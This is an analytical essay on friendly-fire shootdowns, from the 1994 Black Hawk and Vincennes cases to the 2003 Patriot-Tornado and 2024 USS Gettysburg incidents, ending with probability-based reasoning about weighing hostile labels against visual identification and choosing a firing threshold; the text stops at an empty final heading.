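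On 14 April 1994, two American fighter pilots mistook a pair of Black Hawk helicopters for Hinds. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report by the US Congress's audit office, reviews the Air Force investigation and reprints the opinion of the general who led it.

The United States and its allies had barred Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq to protect the Kurds there. The US Army Black Hawks were flying through this no-fly zone from Zakhu to Irbil with 26 people on board, including American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser.

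Two US Air Force F-15s were searching the zone with radar at the same time. No other aircraft was supposed to enter until fighters had completed this search, so the pilots had reason to think that anything they found was not friendly. The day's flight schedule mentioned the Black Hawk helicopters but said "as required" instead of giving times. The crew of an AWACS radar aircraft knew that the helicopters had left Zakhu and were heading into the zone, but the F-15 pilots didn't.

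The pilots found two slow contacts on radar and reported them twice to the AWACS, but nobody in the AWACS crew told them about the Black Hawks. The helicopter crews could not hear these calls because they were on a different radio frequency.

#### The IFF checks

Both pilots interrogated the contacts by IFF, using Mode I, a general code with 32 settings, and Mode IV, the encrypted system that earlier sections call Mode 4. Neither pilot received a Mode I reply. The lead pilot saw a friendly reply for about a second on his first Mode IV attempt, but got no reply on two further attempts. His wingman tried Mode IV once and got no reply.

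The Black Hawks were using the Mode I code for flights outside the zone. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely did the same and that nobody had told them it was wrong. The head of the investigation concluded that the wrong code explained the missing Mode I reply, but GAO disagreed. Given the settings that the lead pilot described, two of his attempts should have displayed a Mode I reply with any code. The AWACS was also receiving replies from the helicopters, intermittently from about seven minutes before the shootdown and then continuously for two minutes, until the aircraft were too close together on the display to tell apart.

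The investigators could not establish why Mode IV failed. They listed several possibilities:

- Both pilots had selected the wrong mode.
- Both F-15s had processed the replies incorrectly.
- The helicopters had the wrong codes loaded.
- The two helicopters' replies had overlapped and garbled each other.
- Mountains had blocked the signal to the low-flying helicopters.

The commander of the US Army in Europe objected that nothing in the report supported the claim that the codes had been loaded wrongly. Tests found no fault in the lead F-15's equipment. The wingman's set failed to display Mode IV test signals while still in the aircraft, but laboratory tests found no problem that would have affected its operation. One helicopter's transponder had been destroyed. The other helicopter's transponder had been switched on, but the laboratory couldn't determine whether it had been fully working.

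A friendly reply that lasts only a second seems to fit an intermittent cause, such as terrain or overlapping signals, better than a wrong code in both helicopters, because a wrong code should have prevented any friendly reply.

The lead pilot mentioned the friendly reply on the day of the shootdown. Nine days later, he testified that it had lasted only a second and attributed it to an "anomaly" in the system. But an Iraqi helicopter should almost never produce a valid encrypted reply, even briefly, whereas a friendly helicopter flying low among mountains could easily answer once and then drop out. So the Mode IV results suggested a friendly aircraft, unless the F-15's set was prone to showing false friendly replies. Pilots who flew the same two F-15s just before and after the shootdown reported no trouble with their IFF.

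#### Two short looks

Without a consistent reply, the pilots had to identify the contacts by eye, and each made a single pass. The lead pilot told GAO that he stayed high as long as he could because he was worried about ground fire, flying into the ground and a possible threat from the air. He then dropped down and looked for three to four seconds. The wingman looked for two to three seconds, from farther away.

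The investigators filmed an F-15 approaching a Black Hawk at various heights, distances and angles. They concluded that the pilots had probably been too fast, too high and too far away to see the helicopters' markings. GAO gives no figures for the speed or distance of the passes. A fighter flying at 200 metres a second, for example, would cover 600 to 800 metres in a look of three to four seconds, so for most of that time the pilot would be farther from the helicopter than at the closest point.

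The lead pilot identified the Black Hawks as Hinds. The Black Hawks carried fuel tanks on stub wings, where Hinds carry weapons. Neither pilot had received recent, adequate training in recognising aircraft, and both said they had not noticed the differences between the two types.

He had even less evidence about whose helicopters they were. He told GAO that he saw no Iraqi flag and that the helicopters weren't behaving in a hostile way. After misidentifying them by eye as Hinds, he assumed they were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq, although he acknowledged that Syria and Iran also had Hinds.

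The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm the identification. The wingman answered "Tally two", meaning two aircraft in sight. He later said he meant only that he had seen two helicopters. The Air Force investigators concluded that the lead pilot could reasonably have taken the answer as independent confirmation of two Hinds. The wingman was an instructor and commanded the squadron, which probably made his apparent agreement more convincing.

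The order of these radio calls is disputed. An officer who later examined the charges against the wingman thought it more likely that the lead pilot had announced the attack before the wingman answered, which would have relieved the wingman of his duty to identify the helicopters separately. In either case, only the lead pilot had identified them as Hinds, and the wingman did not tell him that he couldn't identify them.

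The lead pilot fired one missile and shot down the rear helicopter. On his instruction, the wingman shot down the other. All 26 people on board died.

### Did the IFF result distort the look?

The failed IFF checks before the shootdown may have made the lead pilot expect an enemy, and he may have seen a Hind because he expected one. This fits the order of events, since he looked at an ambiguous shape after several electronic checks had, in his view, failed to show a friend. The experiments on order effects also make such an influence plausible.

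GAO describes no warning tone or hostile label that marked the Black Hawks as a threat, so this was not a false threat indication in the sense of a false alarm. The IFF equipment had failed to confirm that the helicopters were friendly, which left their status unknown, and the pilots made a visual check, as their rules required. If the IFF result biased the lead pilot, it was because he treated "unknown" as closer to "hostile" than it was.

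He also seems to have expected an enemy before the IFF checks. He believed that no friendly aircraft should be in the zone yet, and he said he judged the helicopters' nationality from their location, not from their lack of an IFF reply. When a friendly reply appeared, he dismissed it. His expectation seems more likely to have affected how he read the IFF result than the reverse, though he gave his explanation after the shootdown and it may not describe what he thought at the time.

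The wingman's account also fits this reading poorly. He had the same briefing and had received no reply to his own IFF check, but he couldn't identify the two helicopters he saw. His view was shorter and more distant, so he may have seen too little to form a false impression. Still, the missing reply was not enough by itself to make a pilot see a Hind.

Alternatively, bad coordination and poor recognition training may be enough to explain the mistake. The schedule gave no flight times, the AWACS crew didn't warn the pilots, and the pilots had little practice telling the helicopters apart. A pilot in that position could have mistaken a Black Hawk with fuel tanks for a Hind after looking for a few seconds, even if he had never tried IFF.

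Haste probably also contributed. The rules required the pilots to report an unidentified aircraft to an officer on the AWACS who had the authority to stop an attack, but they didn't contact him. He heard the call identifying the helicopters but did not intervene, and later testified that he had not expected the pilots to act so quickly. The operation's commander thought that rivalry with F-16 pilots had made them rush, since two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later.

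The F-15 pilots had time for another pass. The official directing the day's missions said they could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the slow helicopters left the zone. Officials said the helicopters posed no threat to the F-15s or to the aircraft following them. The wingman told GAO that, in hindsight, they should have made another pass. The lead pilot's fears about flying low gave him reason to be careful, but he could also have asked more questions from a safe height.

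A steady Mode IV reply would probably have prevented the attack, so the IFF failure was very likely necessary for it to happen. A radio call telling the pilots that two Black Hawks were in the area would probably have prevented it too, even with the same IFF failure. But neither judgement shows that the missing reply changed what the lead pilot saw. To test that, researchers would have to give pilots the same brief view after different IFF results and compare what they reported. The investigators' film could show what was visible from an F-15, but not how an expectation affected the pilot.

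The failures of coordination and training are therefore a sufficient explanation, though the IFF result could plausibly have added some distortion. The lead pilot's expectations almost certainly mattered, but the evidence that they came mainly from his equipment is weak.

### The F-15Es over Kuwait

Distance may have been much less of a problem when three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, but the evidence is much poorer. US Central Command's statement that day, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the losses to a mistake by Kuwaiti air defences. It also said that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident, that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time, and that the cause was under investigation.

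The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said the aircraft had not been lost to enemy fire. Kuwait's defence ministry first announced that it had confronted several hostile aerial targets around dawn, then that several American aircraft had crashed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a later list of losses, records three F-15Es destroyed by friendly fire, but it cites CENTCOM and so doesn't independently confirm the official account.

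The claim that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible comes from unnamed sources. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and that a ground-launched missile was no longer the leading theory. CENTCOM declined to comment. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* cites a US official who told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti pilot launched three missiles. It also reports that several Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time.

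Of these accounts, only the third-hand report of a hostile label on radar points directly to a false indication before the pilot looked, and it also goes back to unnamed sources. Air & Space Forces Magazine was unsure whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on, and The Aviationist didn't know which IFF modes were in use or whether the aircraft shared a data link.

Videos provide some physical evidence, although the news outlets could not authenticate them. One appears to show an F-15E spinning towards the ground with its two tail fins missing. Footage of the apparent close-range attack shows an F/A-18 and an F-15E close together in the same frame. Because all six crew members ejected safely, a former fighter pilot inferred that the shots had come from behind, probably from heat-seeking missiles without very large warheads.

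If that video is genuine, the Kuwaiti pilot had at least one chance to see an F-15E within visual range. But two aircraft in the same frame may be some distance apart, especially if one is behind the other, and the video can't show how long the pilot looked or from what distance he decided to fire. From behind, he would have seen two engines and two tail fins, which an F-15E shares with Iran's MiG-29s. A mistake at several kilometres would therefore be easier to understand than one at a few hundred metres, where the aircraft's size and details should have been much harder to mistake.

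A former F/A-18 pilot who spoke to TWZ speculated that a ground controller might have wrongly directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the targets, leading him to see what he wanted to see. This would be close to the mechanism described in the experiments, but the former pilot thought even this explanation was "bordering on implausible".

The three shots are hard to explain as accidental launches. They are somewhat easier to explain if the pilot applied a single identification to the whole formation, or made hurried decisions like those Barber's crews made about their second and third targets. But the public evidence also fits a controller's error, a mistake about the rules for firing, or a deliberate attack.

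Recordings of the radio calls, the IFF checks and the Kuwaiti pilot's display could help investigators narrow down the cause. If the display had shown a hostile label, investigators would still need to ask whether the pilot had looked properly and whether he would have made the same mistake without the label. Until such evidence is public, the case can't serve as an example of a false threat indication causing a shootdown.

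### The F-16 near Hormuz

Even less is certain about the US F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. CENTCOM described an "emergency ejection" off Oman and said the pilot was in good condition, according to World Israel News' *‘WSJ’: US probing whether friendly fire downed F-16 near Hormuz* (2026). The Washington Post cited an official who thought an Iranian missile was the likely cause. A day later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the military was investigating friendly fire.

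The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* reports CNN's reasons for that suspicion. US intelligence had detected no flashes on the ground, and intercepted messages showed Iranian officials asking who had shot the aircraft down. CNN's reporter added that neither enemy fire nor mechanical failure seemed to have been ruled out. Iran's military blamed another American F-16, but it has an obvious interest in doing so. As of 6 December, the inquiry was still open. These reports don't describe what any other pilot saw or what a display indicated.

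### When a look is strong evidence

Visual identification is strong evidence only if the pilot is close enough to see a feature that distinguishes a friend from an enemy. Stub wings with something hanging from them did not distinguish a Black Hawk from a Hind, and two tail fins do not distinguish an F-15E from a MiG-29. If a pilot reports only the aircraft type, the controller can't tell whether the pilot saw such a feature.

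The pilot also has to look without presuming the answer, particularly if the view is poor. The lead F-15 pilot saw little and believed that no friendly aircraft should be there, so his identification added little to what he had already assumed. But to the people listening on the radio, it would have sounded like a sighting of two enemy helicopters.

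## Crews who identify aircraft from displays

Crews of warships and missile batteries usually can't see the aircraft they fire at. A sailor in a ship's combat information centre, or a soldier in a Patriot battery's control station, can check a doubtful label by reading the contact's height, sending another IFF challenge or asking a colleague. All these checks depend on equipment, sometimes the same equipment that produced the label.

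The label also spreads by voice. An operator reads a display and announces what it means, and other people repeat the announcement. Nobody can check every reading during a fight, but a commander who hears "F-14" from three people can't easily tell whether all three examined the contact or two of them believed the third.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The aircraft, an Airbus A300, was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry and the comments of two senior officers who reviewed it, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe.

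Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. One of the ship's guns then jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell in the combat information centre. The airport at Bandar Abbas also served military aircraft, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday.

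No American fighter was in position to inspect the airliner visually. The estimated visibility was 8 to 10 miles, and Vincennes fired when the airliner was about 10 nautical miles (19 kilometres) away. By the usual approximation for haze, the airliner's contrast at that distance would have been at most 2% of its contrast up close.

#### How the airliner became an F-14

An operator first labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. About three minutes after takeoff, the ship's identification supervisor saw a military IFF code, Mode II 1100, on a separate readout. Intelligence had linked this code to Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another operator tagged the contact "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers.

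The Mode II code almost certainly didn't come from the airliner. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment, and the ship's main combat system recorded only the civil code the airport tower had assigned.

The separate readout picked up replies only from a chosen area, which the operator had to move by hand. According to Fogarty, the supervisor selected the airliner near the airport and left the area there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Layers of air over the sea were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Nobody could confirm this, but it would mean the supervisor attached a real signal to the wrong track.

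Some of the crew may have thought of an F-14 earlier. The captain's air defence adviser believed he had heard one reported in the first minute of the flight, before anyone saw the code. He could have misremembered the timing, but he admitted that the holiday warning and the recent arrival of F-14s had influenced him.

The ship's data tapes let investigators compare the aircraft's flight with what the crew believed.

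| Time (UTC) | Recorded altitude | What happened on Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | About 6,000 feet, climbing | The supervisor reports a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | About 7,000 feet, climbing | The ship reports an F-14 to the task force commander; an officer suggests a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 8,400 to 10,000 feet, climbing | The captain holds fire as the aircraft comes within 20 nautical miles |
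| 06:53 | 11,000 to 12,000 feet, climbing | Late in this minute, a crew member begins to report a descent |
| 06:54 | About 13,000 feet, climbing | The captain fires |

#### Evidence that it was an airliner

Flight 655 was climbing steadily inside a civil air corridor and using a civil IFF code. Its speed of about 380 knots was normal for both a climbing Airbus and an F-14 on patrol. The ship's crew had airline schedules at hand, and the identification supervisor looked at one when the contact appeared, but the flight had left 27 minutes late.

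None of this proved that the aircraft was civil. Iranian military aircraft had used civil codes and sometimes followed air routes. Crowe emphasized this and argued that neither the code nor the corridor was conclusive. However, several weak clues can add up to strong evidence, unless a fighter is deliberately imitating an airliner, since it could produce many of the same clues at once.

One officer jumped up and told the captain and his adviser that the contact was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge this, but nobody else challenged the F-14 label.

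About 18 nautical miles away, the captain of the frigate USS Sides judged the same aircraft to be no threat. He based this on its course relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions and the record of earlier flights. Two of his crew remembered identifying it as a regular airline flight and telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not recall being told. The correct identification doesn't seem to have reached Vincennes.

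The F-14 label also weakened one of the checks that might have disproved it. The crew of Vincennes sent repeated radio warnings and treated the lack of an answer as suspicious. On the military distress frequency, they addressed the later warnings to an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot who heard them would have had little reason to reply. On the civil distress frequency, they addressed the warnings to an unknown aircraft, but Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy to monitor it. He also found that the wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling.

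#### The reported descent

Captain Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off because his ship had detected no radar signals from an F-14. In the last half-minute before he decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator, who was relaying updates on the contact, reported that it was descending. It was actually still climbing, and the coordinator's own console would have shown this.

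The coordinator worried that the fight with the gunboats would make senior officers forget about the aircraft, so he reported on the aircraft in every gap on the voice circuit. By the end he was reportedly yelling. The air defence adviser could have read the altitude from the console in front of him, but he passed the descent on to the captain as a fact. He later said he had no reason to doubt the people reporting it.

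The large screens showed the "F-14" tag but could not show live altitude, so anyone who looked up from a console saw the tag without the altitude that cast doubt on it. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on his adviser for the air picture.

Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Crowe doubted that they had concluded this independently. Several people remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. Fogarty found that the air control supervisor's memory of this figure matched the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. Unlike the airline pilots who remembered indicators that had never appeared, the supervisor seems to have remembered a real altitude but placed it too early.

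Two Navy medical specialists suggested that the coordinator's mistake was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of one explanation unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. Fogarty also offered a simpler possibility, that the coordinator confused the aircraft's range with its altitude. The range of an approaching aircraft keeps falling, so someone who made this mistake would report a descent even if they didn't expect an attack. The tapes show what was on his console but not which number he read, so they can't settle the question.

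#### The official view

Fogarty found that the captain had acted prudently on the information he used, and that nobody had been negligent. He also wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's combat system. Crist thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal, and issued the adviser a letter of censure for not checking it. Crowe thought it unlikely that this report was decisive, and the Secretary of Defense withdrew the letter on his recommendation.

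Crist's view of the descent seems more convincing. The captain had already delayed firing because one piece of evidence was missing, so he would probably have taken a report of a steady climb seriously. Crowe had a better argument about the F-14 label. Without it, he wrote, the contact would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have acted the same way.

The crew's mistaken account also spread beyond the ship. The task force commander approved the engagement but had no live data link to check the identification. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with Crowe's first public account, in which the aircraft was outside its usual corridor, diving, and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The Vincennes crew had reported a descent and a speed of 445 knots, or 512 miles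 an hour, so Crowe was probably repeating their account.

Recent experience may have misled American crews about how much of the air traffic was military. In the month before the shootdown, their ships in the region challenged 150 contacts by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were commercial. But the ships were challenging aircraft that already looked suspicious. In one week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman control centre's area.

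### A Patriot battery and a British Tornado, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the type that homes in on radars, as the aircraft began its descent towards its base. The symbol on the screen indicated that a missile was coming straight at the battery.

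The computer compared each track with criteria that covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world. The inquiry found these criteria much too broad and thought they should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

A missing IFF reply was one of the computer's criteria for labeling the track. When the crew interrogated it and got no answer, they probably took this as support for the label, but the computer had already counted the Tornado's missing reply.

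The Tornado had an IFF fault that its crew didn't know about. Ground staff had checked the encrypted Mode 4 system before the flight, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure, and the cockpit did not warn of every such failure. The crew therefore had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without IFF.

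The battery could send Mode 4 challenges but had not loaded the unencrypted Mode 1 codes that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. That is true if the fault affected only Mode 4, but if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the Mode 1 codes would have made no difference.

#### One minute to decide

The soldiers had little evidence against the label. The Tornado was following the published speed and height rules for returning aircraft, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a better picture of the surrounding air traffic would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

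The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But they thought a missile was flying towards them, which made waiting seem especially dangerous.

Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause was that the battery misidentified the aircraft while following its self-defence rules. The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including those rules, the battery's isolation and the crew's training. It found that the crew were fully trained, but that their training had focused on general types of threat, not on Iraqi weapons or false alarms.

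#### Research on Patriot crews

Eleven days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system classified it as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre, who was already worried about what he called operators' "absolute trust in automation", asked researchers to find out why such mistakes had become likely.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this knowledge had not reached the crews' training. It also describes an Army culture that encouraged crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The Army tended to put inexperienced people in important positions and train them through repeated drills that gave little practice in judging unusual situations.

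Hawley traces these problems to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders made over many years, and warns against blaming the operators too much. As engineers automated more of the system, operators went from controlling it to supervising it, but the Army didn't give them the knowledge to do this well.

This is a plausible account of how the Army came to make such mistakes, but it doesn't establish how much trust mattered in the Tornado case. Hawley's team read reports, interviewed people and watched training in 2004, so they could not measure what the soldiers believed during that minute. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but with the same symbol and no IFF reply, they could not easily have shown that the label was wrong.

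Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, point out that designers automate a task because a machine can do it better than a person, then expect a person to notice when the machine is wrong. Hawley and Mares want operators to avoid both "blind faith" and "wholesale mistrust", but an operator can't do this without some way to tell a correct label from an incorrect one. They also report that the weaknesses persisted into 2006, when soldiers preparing to test new Patriot software completed their training events without reaching the required standard.

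### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea and fired at another. Both jets were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The two people in the first jet ejected and survived, and the missile fired at the second jet narrowly missed. Marine Corps Times reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it. The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025.

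Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the carrier's strike group. According to Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*, the group had launched strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, and then spent several hours defending itself against Houthi cruise missiles and drones. The crew therefore had good reason to expect more missiles.

Gettysburg's screens showed two friendly jets as "unknown", and the crew concluded that they were hostile cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

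#### Faults that the crew didn't know about

Several systems that might have identified the jets were working badly. According to the investigation, as quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF sometimes displayed old information, left out replies from the newer Mode 5 system, or failed to match IFF data with tracks shared between ships. Link 16, the data link through which friendly aircraft report their positions, had also become unreliable. It went down for about three hours that evening and came back roughly two hours before the shots.

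Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

The crew on duty did not know that the IFF was faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning. The investigation, as quoted by Marine Corps Times, blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and Link 16 were working.

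Suppose a crew thinks there is a 10% chance that a contact is an enemy, and no enemy can give a valid IFF reply. If friends fail to answer only 2% of the time, a missing reply is 50 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend, and it raises the probability that the contact is an enemy to 85%. If faults make friends seem silent half the time, a missing reply raises that probability only to 18%. A crew that doesn't know about the faults will therefore give a missing reply far too much weight.

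The crew also misunderstood where friendly aircraft were. Gettysburg had not taken part in planning that night's strikes, and members of its watch team did not understand the plan for the aircraft's return. Observers on the ship thought all the jets had already landed, so a jet approaching the carrier to land could look like a missile heading for the carrier.

#### Warnings that didn't stop the firing

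According to The Washington Times, the investigation found "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly. The published accounts don't list them all, so it is hard to judge how clear the evidence was.

Some of the clearest evidence came only after the firing began. The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile, and somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." TWZ reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard. Marine Corps Times adds that the battle watch captain, an officer overseeing the action, did not give an order to stop for almost five minutes.

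The crew fired the two missiles within about a minute of each other. An objection after the first launch could have prevented the second only if it had reached the right person almost at once, and even an immediate cease-fire order might have come too late. The long delay was still dangerous because the crew had targeted a third jet.

#### The findings and the repairs

The investigation judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). TWZ quotes the same phrase with "responsible" instead of "reasonable". Investigators found that the captain had a poor understanding of the situation and that his team couldn't help him correct it. They also criticised others in the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology and failing to voice concerns.

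U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to insufficient joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague seems to be making a mistake. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A joint exercise planned for ten days had been cut to two because there were too few refuelling ships.

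The Navy's summary leaves out the equipment faults. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although its own account includes the broken IFF. The faults seem to have been mainly in software and the connections between systems, which may explain the wording, but they clearly contributed to the mistake.

The captain left the ship in January 2025. The Washington Times notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour, so his departure doesn't show that the Navy punished him. Officials said they had held people accountable but did not publish the details. The commander of US naval forces in Europe and Africa accepted some responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and lack of practice.

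Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. They said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis system and had introduced 15 training initiatives. These figures show that the Navy took the problem seriously, but they don't measure how much less often its ships now misidentify friendly aircraft.

### Where the errors began

| | Vincennes | Patriot and Tornado | Gettysburg |
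|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong identification | F-14 fighter | Anti-radiation missile | Cruise missiles |
| Main starting point | A person attached an IFF code to the wrong aircraft | The computer misclassified an aircraft with a hidden IFF fault | Faulty systems showed friends as "unknown", and people took them for enemies |
| Evidence within the crew's reach | A steady climb on their consoles | Very little | Several signs of friendly aircraft, not all made public |
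| Official view of the decision to fire | Prudent on the information the captain used | Within the self-defence rules | Neither reasonable nor prudent |

The Tornado case is the clearest example of a machine error. On Vincennes, the main sensors measured the aircraft correctly, but people attached the wrong code to it and reported a descent that wasn't happening. The IFF readout's design made it easier to attach the wrong code, since its listening area didn't follow the selected aircraft. On Gettysburg, the misidentification required both machine and human error, because a working IFF would have identified the jets, and a crew that knew about the fault would have had less reason to suspect them.

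*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts the Army's bias towards the system in Patriot with the Navy's bias towards human judgement in Aegis. It treats its Aegis case as an example of harm caused by a bias against automation, which only partly fits Vincennes. The crew believed one another over the ship's data, but apparently because they didn't look at the data, not because they distrusted it. Investigators criticised too much reliance on technology in the case of Gettysburg, which also had Aegis, so the contrast between the two services doesn't reliably predict how a particular crew will behave.

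The two naval inquiries also judged the captains by different standards. Fogarty considered the information the captain of Vincennes used, while the Gettysburg investigators considered all the information available to their captain. By the Gettysburg standard, the decision on Vincennes would look considerably worse, because consoles near the captain showed the aircraft climbing.

Inquiries investigate failures, so these cases can't show how often crews rightly overrule a false label. A crew that doubts a hostile symbol, waits and watches a friendly aircraft land may leave only a log entry. The judgement of Sides's captain became public only because Vincennes fired. To estimate how often crews correctly reject a hostile label, researchers would need records of all the hostile labels crews received, including those they rejected.

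## How to weigh an indication against direct observation

In the example of 1,000 contacts, the warning system flagged 68, of which 19 were hostile, so a flagged contact had a 28% chance of being hostile. Suppose the pilot then looks at one of them, at a distance and in light where pilots correctly identify 90% of hostile aircraft but mistake 10% of other aircraft for enemies. If the warning doesn't influence what the pilot sees, an "enemy" call raises the chance that the aircraft is hostile to 78%, and a "friend" call lowers it to 4%.

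A visual identification is weaker evidence if the warning has biased it. Suppose that, after a warning, pilots identify 95% of hostile aircraft as enemies, but also 50% of non-hostile aircraft. An "enemy" identification then raises the chance that the aircraft is hostile to only 42%.

| Look | Pilot's call | Hostile aircraft, of 19 | Other aircraft, of 49 | Chance that the aircraft is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
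| Independent | Enemy | 17.1 | 4.9 | 78% |
| Independent | Friend | 1.9 | 44.1 | 4% |
| Biased | Enemy | 18.1 | 24.5 | 42% |
| Biased | Friend | 0.9 | 24.5 | 4% |

A pilot who doesn't notice the bias will believe the figure is 78% when it is really 42%. But the bias hardly affects the value of a "friend" call, because a pilot who expects an enemy seldom mistakes a real one for a friend. A pilot who sees a friend despite a hostile label therefore has much better evidence than one who expects an enemy and sees one.

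These rates are invented, but the biased ones are plausible. In the summer trial of 1989, the Stinger crews correctly identified 98% of hostile planes but fired simulated shots at 50% of friendly ones, even though they had no hostile label to mislead them.

Pilots should also be able to answer "can't tell". If hostile and friendly aircraft are equally likely to get that answer, the chance stays at 28%, as it should when the pilot has learned nothing from looking. A pilot who has to choose between "friend" and "enemy" may guess.

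### The firing threshold

Whether to fire also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, *C*₁ the loss from firing on an aircraft that isn't hostile, and *C*₂ the loss from holding fire on one that is. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*₁ from firing and *p* × *C*₂ from holding fire. Firing is the better choice only if

*p* > *C*₁ ÷ (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

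If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. If firing on a friend or an airliner is nine times as bad as holding fire on an enemy, the threshold is 90%. The formula also works for other actions, such as turning away, where *C*₁ is the loss from a needless turn.

| Action | *C*₁ : *C*₂ | Threshold | Warning alone (28%) | Warning and biased "enemy" call (42%) | Warning and independent "enemy" call (78%) |
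|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn away and release flares | 1 : 99 | 1% | Act | Act | Act |
| Fire, equal losses | 1 : 1 | 50% | Hold | Hold | Fire |
| Fire, nine to one | 9 : 1 | 90% | Hold | Hold | Hold |

A pilot can reasonably act on a warning without believing it enough to fire. Pilots often don't need to resolve a disagreement between the label and what they see before they act.

The two losses in the formula are hard to estimate. *C*₁ depends on what the contact might be if it isn't hostile, and an airliner with 290 people on board is a much greater loss than a drone. *C*₂ depends on what a hostile aircraft could actually do. If the two losses would be equal when an enemy attack is certain to succeed, the threshold is 50%. If the attack has only a one in three chance of succeeding, the threshold rises to 75%. The captain of USS Sides in effect made this adjustment in 1988 when he considered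 an F-14's poor ability to attack ships.

The ratio can also be reversed. If a missile may be heading for an aircraft carrier with thousands of people on board, *C*₂ could be nine times *C*₁. The threshold would then fall to 10%, and the warning alone would justify firing. A false "missile" label is particularly dangerous because it both raises the crew's estimate of *p* and lowers the threshold. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and the crew of USS Gettysburg both believed they were facing missiles.

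### Whether to wait for another look

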